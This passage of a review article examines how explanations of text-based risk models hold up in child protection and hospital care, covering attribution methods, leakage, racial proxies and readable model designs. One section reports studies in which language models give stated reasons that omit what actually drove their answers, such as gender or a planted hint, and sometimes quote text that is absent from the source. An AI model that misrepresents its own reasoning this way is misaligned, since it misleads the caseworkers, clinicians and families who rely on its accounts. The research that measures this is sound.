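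Delaunay audited seven language models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Some of the test cases were synthetic emergency notes containing real warning signs, harmless filler and, in a third of cases, a sentence that sounds alarming but has no diagnostic value. One note describes a 31-year-old man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech. He wears reading glasses, has seasonal allergies, and came by ambulance because a relative insisted. One of the models gave a 98.7% probability that he needed immediate care. Four methods ranked the words as follows:

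| Method | Five highest-ranked words |
|---|---|
| Single-word deletion | minutes, droop, glasses, arrived, insistence |
| LIME | droop, slurred, sudden, speech, ambulance |
| KernelSHAP | slurred, ambulance, sudden, emergency, droop |
| KernelSHAP, using log-odds | droop, slurred, sudden, ambulance, emergency |

Several signs of stroke in the note support the same prediction, so no single deletion changed the probability by more than 0.008, and the ranking based on these tiny changes is mostly noise. The other methods did much better, although KernelSHAP ranked "ambulance" second, contrary to Delaunay's statement that they all put the three main stroke words first. A nurse who saw KernelSHAP's list might conclude that the model was relying on how the man had arrived.

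Log-odds can reveal changes that probabilities near 0 or 1 hide, but using them brought no consistent improvement on ordinary text.

Single-word deletion did better overall than the stroke note suggests. When a smaller model from the same family was asked a yes-or-no question, words from the alarming sentences made up 12% of the top words for single-word deletion and 19% for KernelSHAP. Single-word deletion also matched the planted warning signs slightly better, which made its highlights more plausible, but it did clearly worse on the faithfulness tests.

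Delaunay also gave the models explicit rules, such as treating a patient as an emergency if the note contains either of two code words. Because the rule is known, explanations can be checked against it. When either word was enough, 64% of the words that single-word deletion ranked highest were real triggers, compared with 74% for LIME and at least 97% for the Shapley methods. When the rule required both words, every method scored at least 96%. This is strong evidence that Shapley values handle redundant words better, although real case notes don't contain code words.

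LIME was among the least faithful methods on Fan and colleagues' hospital records, but on Delaunay's short texts it did slightly better than KernelSHAP on one measure of comprehensiveness. An agency therefore can't assume that a method ranked highly in a published study will work on its own notes. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in 2022 and found that practitioners mostly resolved it with rules of thumb.

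### What a list of attributions can't settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some problems with attribution methods are unavoidable. Its theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and the baseline score. It is linear if its attributions for the average of two models equal the average of its attributions for each. For moderately flexible classes of models, including neural networks, such a method can be no better than random guessing at showing how a model behaves.

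For example, someone who sees only the equal attributions for "relapse" and "heroin" has to guess whether the model needs one of the words or both.

The theorems show that these methods can fail, but they don't show that failure is usual. Integrated gradients beat random highlighting in all of Fan and colleagues' comparisons, although random highlighting is a weak baseline. Caraker and colleagues' result concerns rankings that change when a model is refit, whereas the theorems apply to a single trained model, so they would still apply to a model that was more stable between refits.

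Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. If a parent asks whether a false accusation raised the score, the agency can remove the accusation from every note that repeats it and run the model again, which answers the question more directly than highlighting words can.

### How much came from the notes?

Before looking at individual words, a doctor may want to know whether a high score came mainly from the notes or from the measurements. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, built a model that can answer this. One network predicts death in hospital from 48 hours of vital signs and similar measurements, and another predicts it from the notes written in the same period. A logistic regression then combines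 the two predictions:

log-odds of death = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two networks' predictions, converted to log-odds and put on a common scale, and b, w₁ and w₂ are the same for every patient. Each product is one network's contribution. On 2,448 test patients the combined model had an AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.855 for the vital signs alone and 0.876 for the notes alone.

The researchers ignore whether contributions are positive or negative when converting them to percentages. If the vital signs contribute +1.2 and the notes −0.8, the shares are 60% and 40%, and someone who reads only "notes: 40%" would miss that the notes lowered the risk. The display also shows each network's own probability, which makes the disagreement visible.

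The notes' median share was about 37%. The two networks' predictions fell on opposite sides of 50% for 16% of the patients, and 28% of those patients died, compared with about 11% overall. In nearly all of these cases, the notes network predicted the higher risk. This may be partly because it tended to overestimate risk before the researchers corrected its probabilities.

The split is exact, but it applies only to the final step. If a nurse writes that a patient's blood pressure is falling, the same fact can raise both predictions, so a 40% share for the notes doesn't mean that they supplied 40% of the information. Because every patient in the study had notes, the split also can't measure how simply having notes affects the prediction.

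For the notes, Bakumenko and colleagues then use integrated gradients with padding as the baseline. The software joins split words back together, keeps only the highest value for a repeated word, drops common words, and pairs negations with the next word, as in "denies pain". It then hides anything below a fifth of the strongest value. The method scored phrases such as "poor prognosis" as raising the predicted risk and "transfer to step-down" (a move to a less intensive ward) as lowering it.

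The cleaned-up list is far easier to read than raw token scores, but it no longer adds up to the change in the prediction. Printing "denies pain" as a pair also doesn't show that the network handled the negation correctly. The researchers don't report testing whether the highlights are faithful to the network's computation, so the list of phrases is only plausible, though the split between the two networks is exact.

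### Reasons that a language model writes itself

A language model can also explain a prediction in ordinary sentences, which may be easier to read than highlights. But it generates these sentences in the same way as any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the model has no access to information about how it made the prediction, so its stated reasons are unlikely to come from introspection. Researchers can test these reasons by changing the facts given to the model and checking whether the prediction changes as the reasons imply.

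In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' explanations cite the information that affects their answers. They took 30 questions from medical licensing exams, removed one piece of information at a time, and collected 50 responses to each version. They then measured the correlation between each piece's effect on the answers and how often the explanations cited it. The correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, and all three models are now old.

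One question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses to eat. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than any other detail in the question. The model's explanations never included it, though they always included her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

Later experiments used more questions or newer models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 100 exam questions and quote the text behind each step of their reasoning. Blanking out the text for one step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six mostly smaller models on 150 questions. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23% of the time overall, 21% for correct answers and 40%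 for wrong ones.

These percentages probably make the explanations look worse than they are. An accurate explanation of the "relapse or heroin" model would cite both words, but deleting only one would not change the prediction. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, which may also be why removing one clue changed correct answers less often. A multiple-choice answer can also stay the same while the model's confidence in it falls.

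*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) tested a task closer to risk prediction, with long documents and predicted probabilities. Two recent models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, read plans for clinical trials, predicted whether each trial would finish or stop early, and quoted up to five passages as evidence. Deleting the quoted passages changed the predicted probability 1.4 times as much as deleting random passages for deepseek-v4-flash, and 1.2 times as much for GPT-5.6-terra. The ratio was 2.6 for a simple weighted sum, whose reasons come directly from its weights. In 37% of cases, deepseek-v4-flash returned exactly the same probability after all the passages it had quoted were deleted.

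On a second task, predicting the number of participants, the language models did as well as the weighted sum, with ratios of 1.8 to 1.9. So the faithfulness of a model's reasons can depend on what it is predicting. But on both tasks, 16% to 19% of the models' quotations could not be found in the trial plans. In child protection, a caseworker could end up searching the case notes for a quotation that isn't there.

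Leaving out a fact that changes the answer is harder to excuse than citing an unnecessary one, because redundancy can't explain the omission. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and still chose the woman 70% of the time after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender.

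Afolabi and colleagues found a similar problem when they added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The three models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. A note in which a colleague recommends removing a child could act as such a hint, and the written explanation might then cite other parts of the file but leave out the recommendation.

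Some evidence also favors written reasons, which may be useful even when incomplete if they help someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by showing a second model one patient's diabetes assessment and the reasoning behind it, then asking it to predict the assessment of a slightly different patient. The paper concludes that the explanations help. Helping with prediction is a reasonable standard for a caseworker who wants to know when to expect a high score, but a reason can meet it and still leave out something that mattered to one family.

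A family may prefer to ask what would have lowered the score. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), researchers asked models to revise the facts of a case so that their own prediction would change. The revisions nearly always changed the prediction, but they usually altered far more than necessary. If a model tells a parent that the score would have been low with no earlier referrals, no arrests and a different home, that may be true without showing which of the three mattered.

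Two papers describe better tests. *TRIAGE* (2026), which predicts death in intensive care, has a procedure for erasing every piece of data behind a stated reason, so that the model can't keep using a fact that is recorded in more than one place. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) checks each cited value against the patient's record, then compares the effect of hiding the cited evidence with that of hiding the same amount of randomly chosen evidence. An agency could run both tests on case notes. It would need to give the model the same instructions as in daily work, because *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that asking for an explanation can itself change the prediction.

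## What the influential words stand for

A faithful explanation can still mislead the reader. A list of influential words may correctly show that "hearing" or "whooped" raised a child's score, but it doesn't show why someone at the agency typed those words. That person may have been justifying a decision or repeating what a neighbor had said.

### Notes that contain the decision

Besides their main experiment, Field and colleagues ran a test with notes that staff wrote while investigating the new referral. They trained random forests to predict whether the agency would accept the family for services, and whether the child would enter care within two years:

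| Outcome | AUC, structured-only | AUC with investigation notes |
|---|---|---|
| Family accepted for services | 0.772 | 0.861 |
| Child enters care | 0.759 | 0.805 |

Notes written before the referral raised the overall AUC by only 0.005, so an agency that saw these figures might conclude that investigation notes are a very good source of information about risk.

The researchers trained a logistic regression on the text alone and looked at its largest weights. For the service decision, the top word stems included "decis" (decision), "hear" (hearing), "servic" (service) and "crisi" (crisis). For entry into care, they included "foster", "placement" and "hear" again. Caseworkers use notes to document and justify their decisions, so part of the gain probably came from leakage, where the input records the decision or outcome the model is supposed to predict.

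Suppose a caseworker writes, "Decision: accept for services. Hearing on Tuesday." A model that predicts acceptance from this note will be right, and an explanation that highlights "decision" and "services" will be faithful. But the prediction is useless because the caseworker already knows the outcome. If the agency used the model earlier, before anyone had written down the decision, the model would perform worse than it did in testing.

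Some of the gain may be legitimate, because investigators record evidence that no database contains, such as an untreated injury. "Crisis" could refer to a crisis in the family or to a crisis service that the agency has arranged. The weights also come from a different model than the AUCs, so they are only a strong hint of leakage. To find out how much of the gain is leakage, developers could remove every note written on or after the day of the decision and retrain the model.

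This leak was easy to spot because the words were obvious, but others would be harder to find in a list of weights. If an agency sends accepted families to 50 different service providers, each provider's name appears rarely, and the leak is spread over 50 small weights. A caseworker who has arranged a removal might mention a car seat or a change of school, and neither term looks like a record of that decision. The amount of text can also leak the outcome if staff write more about families whose cases stay open.

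Filtering out notes dated after the official decision wouldn't remove every note shaped by the caseworker's opinion. A caseworker may make up their mind on the first visit and spend the next month writing down evidence for that view. Those notes all come before the decision, so they would stay in the data, and a model trained on them would partly be predicting the caseworker's opinion.

Hospital notes can cause the same problem. In Bakumenko and colleagues' intensive care model, "poor prognosis" raised the predicted risk of death, but that phrase is itself a clinician's prediction. "Transfer to step-down" lowered the predicted risk, and doctors arrange that transfer for patients who are improving. A doctor who treats this model's score as a second opinion may therefore be relying partly on judgments the staff had already made.

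### "Whooped" and "spanked"

A word can also be a proxy for something else, such as race. Field and colleagues looked for words that were more common in notes about Black families than in notes about White families, or the reverse. They counted a family as Black or White if the agency's records listed more than half of the clients on the case or referral as that race. Those records reflect how staff perceived the clients' race.

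Simply comparing frequencies would produce a list full of rare words, because a word that occurs three times in one set of notes and never in the other has an infinite ratio. The researchers therefore used log-odds with a Dirichlet prior, a method that political scientists developed to compare the language of opposing parties. In slightly simplified form, a word's score is:

score = [ln((a + p) / (A − a)) − ln((b + p) / (B − b))] / √(1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p))

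Here a is the number of times the word occurs in one set of notes and A is the total number of words in that set. The comparison notes have the corresponding counts b and B. The prior, p, adds some imaginary occurrences to both sets, which pulls the ratio for a rare word toward 1. Dividing by the square root then lowers the score of any word whose ratio is uncertain. In this invented example, each set has a million words:

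| Word | Count in one set | Count in the other | Prior | Difference in log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whooped | 90 | 30 | 10 | 0.92 | 4.9 |
| trampoline | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.2 |

"Trampoline" has the larger difference but the lower score, because three occurrences are weak evidence. A high score means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but in a collection of 3.1 million notes even small differences can get high scores.

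For each overrepresented word, the researchers also used embeddings to find three words that appear in similar contexts but don't have the same racial association. These are words that the writer might have used instead. Some of the results were:

| Word | More common in notes about | Score | Similar words without the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| belt | Black families | 47.4 | spatula, paddle, spanked |
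| informed | Black families | 37.8 | stated, reported, also |
| whooped | Black families | 24.0 | spanked, smacked, paddled |
| heroin | White families | 41.9 | crack, ecstasy, crack-cocaine |
| anxiety | White families | 34.3 | unmedicated, schizophrenia, schizoaffective |

Some of these differences probably reflect what happened in the families. Notes about White families more often discussed drug use, and notes about Black families more often discussed punishment and basic needs such as housing. But "whooped" and "spanked" can describe the same act, and the notes about Black families often contained African American English because caseworkers often quote the people they interview.

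Suppose a model gives "whooped" a weight of 1.2 and "spanked" a weight of 0.7 (invented numbers). Two parents hit their children in the same way, and two caseworkers quote them accurately. If the two words have the same feature value and the notes are otherwise alike, the child whose parent said "whooped" gets a higher score. An explanation that highlights "whooped" would be faithful to the model, and a screener would reasonably read it as a reference to physical punishment. But the screener couldn't tell from it that "spanked" would have counted for less.

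### Who got the extra false positives

Differences in wording don't necessarily make a model's errors more unequal, so Field and colleagues measured the errors directly. The gap here is the rate for Black children minus the rate for White children, in percentage points:

| Test cases | Error rate | Model | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | False positive | Structured-only | 20.79% | 19.69% | +1.09 |
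| All | False positive | Hybrid | 20.36% | 20.01% | +0.35 |
| All | False negative | Structured-only | 43.19% | 46.06% | −2.87 |
| All | False negative | Hybrid | 42.54% | 46.54% | −4.00 |
| With notes | False positive | Structured-only | 33.42% | 30.70% | +2.72 |
| With notes | False positive | Hybrid | 43.55% | 37.37% | +6.17 |
| With notes | False negative | Structured-only | 40.55% | 41.47% | −0.92 |
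| With notes | False negative | Hybrid | 28.24% | 32.68% | −4.44 |

The researchers found little evidence that adding notes made racial bias worse, which is a fair summary of the test cases as a whole. The gap in false positives shrank. Black children were still more likely than White children to get a high-risk flag, but the difference fell from 3.18 to 2.73 percentage points. But among children with notes, the gap in false positives more than doubled, from 2.72 to 6.17 points.

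Both results are possible because the hybrid model moved flags from children without notes to children with notes. The published rates imply that, among children who stayed home, it wrongly flagged about 145 more Black children and 105 more White children with notes than the structured-only model did. It also wrongly flagged about 170 fewer Black children and 90 fewer White children without notes. The improvement for Black families without notes roughly canceled out the harm to Black families with notes.

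The wider gap doesn't by itself prove unfairness. Among the children with notes, about 24% of the Black children later entered care, compared with about 16% of the White children. A model that uses the same threshold for two groups with different rates will usually flag more children in the group with the higher rate, including more who stay home. The hybrid model also missed far fewer of the Black children who later entered care.

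That is a benefit if the removals mostly reflect real danger, because the hybrid then found more children who needed help. If agencies and courts remove Black children too readily, the hybrid only became better at predicting those decisions. The error rates can't show which is the case, because they are calculated as if every removal were correct. Field and colleagues acknowledge that the removals may reflect racial bias.

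An auditor would have to calculate the error rates separately for children with notes to find the 6.17-point gap, because word weights and highlights don't show it.

### Race without the racial terms

Models can still infer a patient's race from notes after explicit mentions of it are deleted. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed terms such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes about nearly 58,000 Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and New York. From the New York notes they also removed neighborhoods and other place names that could indicate race. Models could still distinguish Black patients from White patients with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

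Some of the most predictive words were medical, such as "sickle", from sickle cell disease. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" were associated with White patients, perhaps because nurses are less likely to notice these signs on darker skin. "Husband" was also associated with White patients. White women were more likely to be married, but even among married women, it appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients.

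Notes can still reveal race after the most suspicious words are removed. When the researchers deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC for predicting race fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. An auditor who checks the top 50 words on a list of weights could therefore approve a model that still has much information about race, spread over thousands of ordinary words.

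Adam and colleagues also asked 42 doctors to guess patients' race from ten of the redacted notes. The doctors were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The model would have done no better on these ten notes, because the researchers had picked four that it classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about. The doctors' low accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it would otherwise be that people can't supervise a model. A better reason for concern is that doctors who said they had "some idea" of the patient's race were right only 40% of the time.

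To test whether hidden information about race can affect decisions, the researchers ran a simulation with real notes and an invented treatment. They randomly made half of the patients eligible, then gave the treatment to a smaller share of eligible Black patients than of eligible White patients. A logistic regression trained on the redacted notes and each patient's eligibility learned part of this bias. When the gap was 10 percentage points, the model recommended treatment to Black patients about 3 points less often than to White patients, and when the gap was 30 points, nearly 10 points less often.

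These models are now old, but newer ones also pick up race. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) tested three language models on hospital sentences with indirect cues, such as a note that a patient needed a Spanish interpreter. The cues activated internal units associated with countries, languages and cultures. Deleting the words "Black" and "White" would not remove such cues.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, tried to recover race from the vectors that a language model produces while summarizing hospital notes. They withheld the race field, although the notes could still have mentioned race. With five equally common groups, guessing would be right 20% of the time. A classifier using the average of the token vectors was right about 32% of the time. The researchers then trained the language model to make race harder to recover from a different vector,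 the one for the last token. Accuracy on that vector fell to about 20%, but accuracy on the averaged vector stayed at about 32%. An agency that tests one vector and finds no sign of race may therefore miss it in others.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) examined two of Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Only 4.3% of the discharge summaries they used mentioned race, but a single feature predicted whether the patient was Black, with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. The feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

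They then increased that feature's activity artificially and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Doing the same with a feature for White patients changed the share by less than 10 points in both. None of the models' written reasons mentioned race. The results show that race can change a prediction without appearing in the written explanation. They don't show how biased the models are in normal use, because this intervention is much stronger than anything in an ordinary note.

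A model can contain information about race without using it for a particular task. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (2026) found that the features that predicted race from pathology reports overlapped very little with those that predicted where a cancer had started. Removing the shared features barely changed accuracy for the three largest racial groups. The overlap is probably larger in child protection, because case notes describe people's homes and behavior rather than tissue, and the outcome itself differs by race.

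Structured data can also contain proxies. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Leaving out the notes removes one route by which race can affect a score, but an agency still has to check the structured features.

### The person who wrote the note

Some words mainly record the writer's attitude. "The patient reports pain" and "the patient claims to be in pain" describe the same complaint, but the second expresses doubt. Beach and colleagues studied 13 million notes from a US health system and found that clinicians were more likely to cast doubt on Black patients' sincerity or competence than on White patients', as Medical Economics reported. Terms that undermined a patient's credibility appeared in only 0.82% of the notes, according to HealthDay (2025). If a model learned to give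 "claims" a weight, the clinician's suspicion would become part of those patients' scores.

UHN's *Building Fairer AI for Health Care* (2026) describes related work at a Toronto hospital network, where researchers traced many of the differences in AI performance between patient groups to how providers had written the notes. Adding fairness rules during training helped some models but made others less accurate.

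In child protection, the most detailed case against predicting risk from notes comes from researchers who had once suggested the idea. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* analyzes 12,391 notes about 462 families at an agency in the US Midwest, using a topic model that the researchers steered toward four subjects: risks, strengths, money and housing problems, and procedure. Of the model's 19 topics, only four were mainly about risks within the family, while eight were about procedure, such as court hearings, missed visits and unanswered voicemails. The steering affects these numbers, but caseworkers clearly write a lot about the agency's own work.

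The same event can look very different depending on how a caseworker records it. One mother told her caseworker that her landlord was slow to deal with rodents. The caseworker called the landlord to hurry him up, but then did a home safety assessment that put the problem permanently on the mother's record. In another case, parents missed supervised visits with their son because they were looking for a stable home, which they thought the judge wanted. A model could treat "rodent" and "missed" as signs of risk, so the mother's request for help would count against her. The explanation would accurately list both words.

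Caseworkers also leave things out of their notes. Some described a child's mood on the drive to an appointment, and others wrote down little more than the time. Inexperienced caseworkers may omit their own mistakes. One case manager said she was uncomfortable with joint visits by parents with a history of domestic violence, and required one parent to complete an assessment first. The researchers learned about her discomfort only because another worker had written it down.

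Solved problems can also stay in the file. A child who was bullied in March may have changed schools by May, but a count of words from the whole year still includes "bullied". The researchers argue that a risk score based on such notes treats passing events as lasting characteristics of a family.

The researchers avoided investigators' notes, which contained first impressions and sometimes contradictory facts, and chose notes by a team that worked with families for longer. A hotline model can't leave out investigators' notes, because for many families those are the only earlier notes. However, the researchers didn't build a risk model from the notes they chose, so their examples show what can go wrong but not how often it would change a score.

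### The case for context

An earlier comparison by some of the same researchers gives the best argument for using notes. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, studied the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form on which caseworkers rate risk factors from 0 to 5. Another team had already read the notes from 2,000 cases and coded the risks they described. Saxena and colleagues compared these codes with the caseworkers' ratings on the form:

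| Risk factor | Risk in the notes, none on the form | No risk in the notes, moderate or higher on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's negative emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Child's difficult behavior | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The first column of percentages covers cases where the notes described a risk, and the second covers cases where they did not. In almost a third of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the form did not indicate one. A model that used only structured data, including these ratings, would have missed the problem too.

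The same caseworker normally wrote the notes and filled in the form, so a mismatch doesn't show which one was wrong. Sometimes both could be right. If a child had been abused but the other parent was now keeping the child safe, the caseworker might rate the abuse as high-risk on the form and explain in the notes that the danger had passed. Saxena and colleagues conclude that people need both sources to make a decision.

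Their results also suggest that structured features, like notes, can reflect a caseworker's opinion. The parent's "cooperation with agency" was one of the strongest predictors in a model that predicted overall risk from the form. Each additional point of risk on this item multiplied the odds of a higher overall risk rating by about 1.5. The item also correlated strongly with the caseworker's ratings of parenting skills and nurturance. A parent who argues with a caseworker could plausibly get worse ratings on all three. A cooperation score of 4 can come from the same bad meeting as a note that the "mother was hostile", even though the score looks more objective.

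Leaving the notes out of a risk model discards useful context and doesn't remove caseworkers' opinions. This is a good reason for someone to read the notes before making a decision, but a much weaker reason to add word counts to a score. The people who coded the Washington notes read whole accounts and judged how serious each problem was, which a bag-of-words model can't do.

A modern language model could get much closer to what those readers did, and could often distinguish a grandmother's accusation from something the caseworker saw. That would fix many of the problems with word counts, but it wouldn't reveal what a caseworker chose to leave out or whether the grandmother was telling the truth.

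The measured benefit in Field and colleagues' study was also small, and it came with a wider racial gap in false positives among the children who had notes. On this evidence, notes are more useful when a caseworker reads them than when a model uses them to predict removal. If an agency does use such a model, a highlighted word should at least lead the caseworker back to the original sentence, so they can check whose words it records and whether the agency had already made its decision.

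## Models designed so that their use of text can be read

Highlights, attributions and written reasons describe an existing model, and they can be wrong. Developers could instead build a model that people can read directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known argument for doing so whenever a prediction can seriously affect someone's life.

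### The argument and two replies

Rudin argues that no explanation of a complicated model can be completely right, because one that reproduced everything the model computes would make the model unnecessary. If explanations agree with the model in 90% of cases, a parent can't tell whether the one they were given is among the 10% that are wrong.

This argument is convincing for methods like LIME, which imitate a model with a simpler one, but it doesn't apply to every explanation. If an agency deletes a false accusation from the notes and runs the model again, the new score is exactly what the model predicts without the accusation, although it shows only the effect of that deletion. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues more modestly that explanations added after training can succeed but aren't guaranteed to, because developers trained the model only to predict well.

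Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. A model with three rules about age, sex and earlier offenses had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Using more factors also leaves more room for mistakes in data entry. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

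Critics reply that readable models do lose accuracy, and researchers still disagree about how often. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the question contentious, partly because there is no objective measure of how readable a model is. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which readable models lost a limited amount of accuracy. Allegheny's structured data partly supports both sides. Choosing 71 features carefully raised the AUC of a logistic regression from 0.70 to 0.74, which fits Rudin's view that good preparation matters more than a complicated model, but XGBoost reached 0.80.

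Another reply is that a readable design may only move the opacity elsewhere. If a formula adds up ten inputs and a neural network produced each of them, a reader can check the addition but not the inputs. This is a serious problem for notes, which have no naturally meaningful features until a person or software creates them. Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data that already has such features.

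Rudin proposes banning black-box models for some high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organizations to report how accurate a readable model would be. Field and colleagues' results already allow this comparison. The forest's AUC was 0.015 higher than the hybrid logistic regression's, and an agency would have to decide whether that gain justified using a model made of 500 unreadable trees.

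### A separate score for every section

K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, built a model called CALM for notes with fixed sections, such as "medications" and "physical exam". A language model processes each section without access to the others and gives it a score. CALM then averages the scores:

log-odds of death = b + (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

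Here s₁ to sₘ are the scores of the m sections, and b is the same for every patient. Suppose b is −2 and a note has four sections, with scores of 4, 2, 1 and −1. The average is 1.5, so the log-odds are −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 38%. If the first section had scored 0 instead, the probability would be 18%.

These scores are faithful by definition because the model uses them to make the prediction. They also avoid a problem with deleting words one at a time, where the effect of a deletion can depend on the words that remain. If two sections both mention heroin, rewriting one changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the other contains.

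To find out what this costs, the researchers trained ordinary language models on whole notes and CALM versions of the same models. They used three datasets from intensive care and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR):

| Data | Parts | Outcome | Ordinary model | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission notes | 8 sections | Death in hospital | 0.532 | 0.496 |
| The same notes, turned into questions and answers | 50 answers | Death in hospital | 0.467 | 0.451 |
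| Long discharge notes | 22 sections | Death within 30 days of leaving | 0.258 | 0.268 |

The first two rows are for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The third is for a smaller version, because the long notes made the larger one hard to train. The numbers in the third row are lower largely because deaths were rarer, at 3% of test patients instead of 10%.

Averaged over seven language models, CALM scored about 0.03 lower on the admission notes and 0.02 lower on the questions and answers. On the discharge notes, it scored slightly higher for all four models tested. But only 261 of the 7,568 test patients died, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance, and CALM had a lower ordinary AUC for two of the four models. Overall, CALM appears to reduce performance slightly on some notes, with no clear reduction on others.

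A reader still can't see how CALM uses the text within a section. The two most influential sections of the admission notes were the history of the present illness and, surprisingly, allergies, but CALM doesn't show why allergies mattered. The reason could be medical or a writing habit, such as what staff enter when a patient is too ill to answer questions.

Shorter parts make such problems easier to find. In the version with 50 questions, the researchers could list common answers next to their scores, and noticed that "Room air" and "Room air (RA)" had different scores even though both mean that the patient is breathing without extra oxygen. Someone looking at a single score for a whole page of text would probably have missed this.

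The additive design also loses information that depends on two sections together. A bruise on the shin is ordinary for a toddler learning to walk but alarming for a newborn. If the age is in one section and the bruise in another, CALM has to add the same amount for the bruise in both cases.

K and colleagues tried to recover some of this by adding a score for every pair of sections. Eight sections have 28 pairs, which a person could still look through, but 50 answers have 1,225. The paper reports that pairs improved accuracy, but its results are mixed. With pairs, the AUC-PR for Qwen3-8B ranged from 0.482 to 0.504 depending on the settings, compared with 0.496 without them. For another model, all four settings did slightly worse than plain CALM.

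The researchers got better results by training CALM to imitate the ordinary model's probabilities as well as to predict the real outcomes. This raised the AUC-PR for Qwen3-8B to as much as 0.517 and more than halved the gap, without adding anything for the reader to read.

CALM would be harder to use in child protection because case notes don't have the same sections in every file. If an agency treated each note as a section, one alarming note would barely change the score in a file with 128 notes, the average in Field and colleagues' county, because the formula divides by the number of sections. Before using CALM, the agency would have to sort the notes' contents into fixed topics, and that step would need its own explanation.

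### Labels for what happens inside a network

Instead of dividing the note, researchers can try to divide the network's internal activity into parts that people can name. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting h, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network, as a sum of features:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each d is a feature's direction, which is the same for every note, and each z is how active that feature is for this token. Training pushes the sum toward h while keeping nearly all the z values at zero. Ideally, each feature will then respond to one recognizable thing, such as kidney failure.

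Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used autoencoders in a method called CAST to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. Their main autoencoders had 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active for any token. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to describe what the ten passages that most activated each feature had in common, and to label the feature as related to mortality or as an artifact, such as a line break or a placeholder for a deleted name. They ran the labeling three times and treated a feature as an artifact only if all three runs labeled it as one.

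CAST then subtracts the artifact features from the network's internal activity and trains the later layers on what is left:

h′ = h − Σ zⱼdⱼ (over the artifact features)

For each remaining feature, CAST estimates how much the prediction would change without it. It multiplies the feature's activity by the gradient of the score in that feature's direction and adds up the results over all tokens.

Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary training and with simply deleting the identified artifacts from the text beforehand. They also tested a weighted sum of the features. The AUC-PR results for their main type of autoencoder, inserted at two different layers of two networks, were:

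| Network and layer | Ordinary training | Artifacts deleted from text | CAST | Weighted sum of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.236 | 0.164 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.231 | 0.245 | 0.246 | 0.218 |
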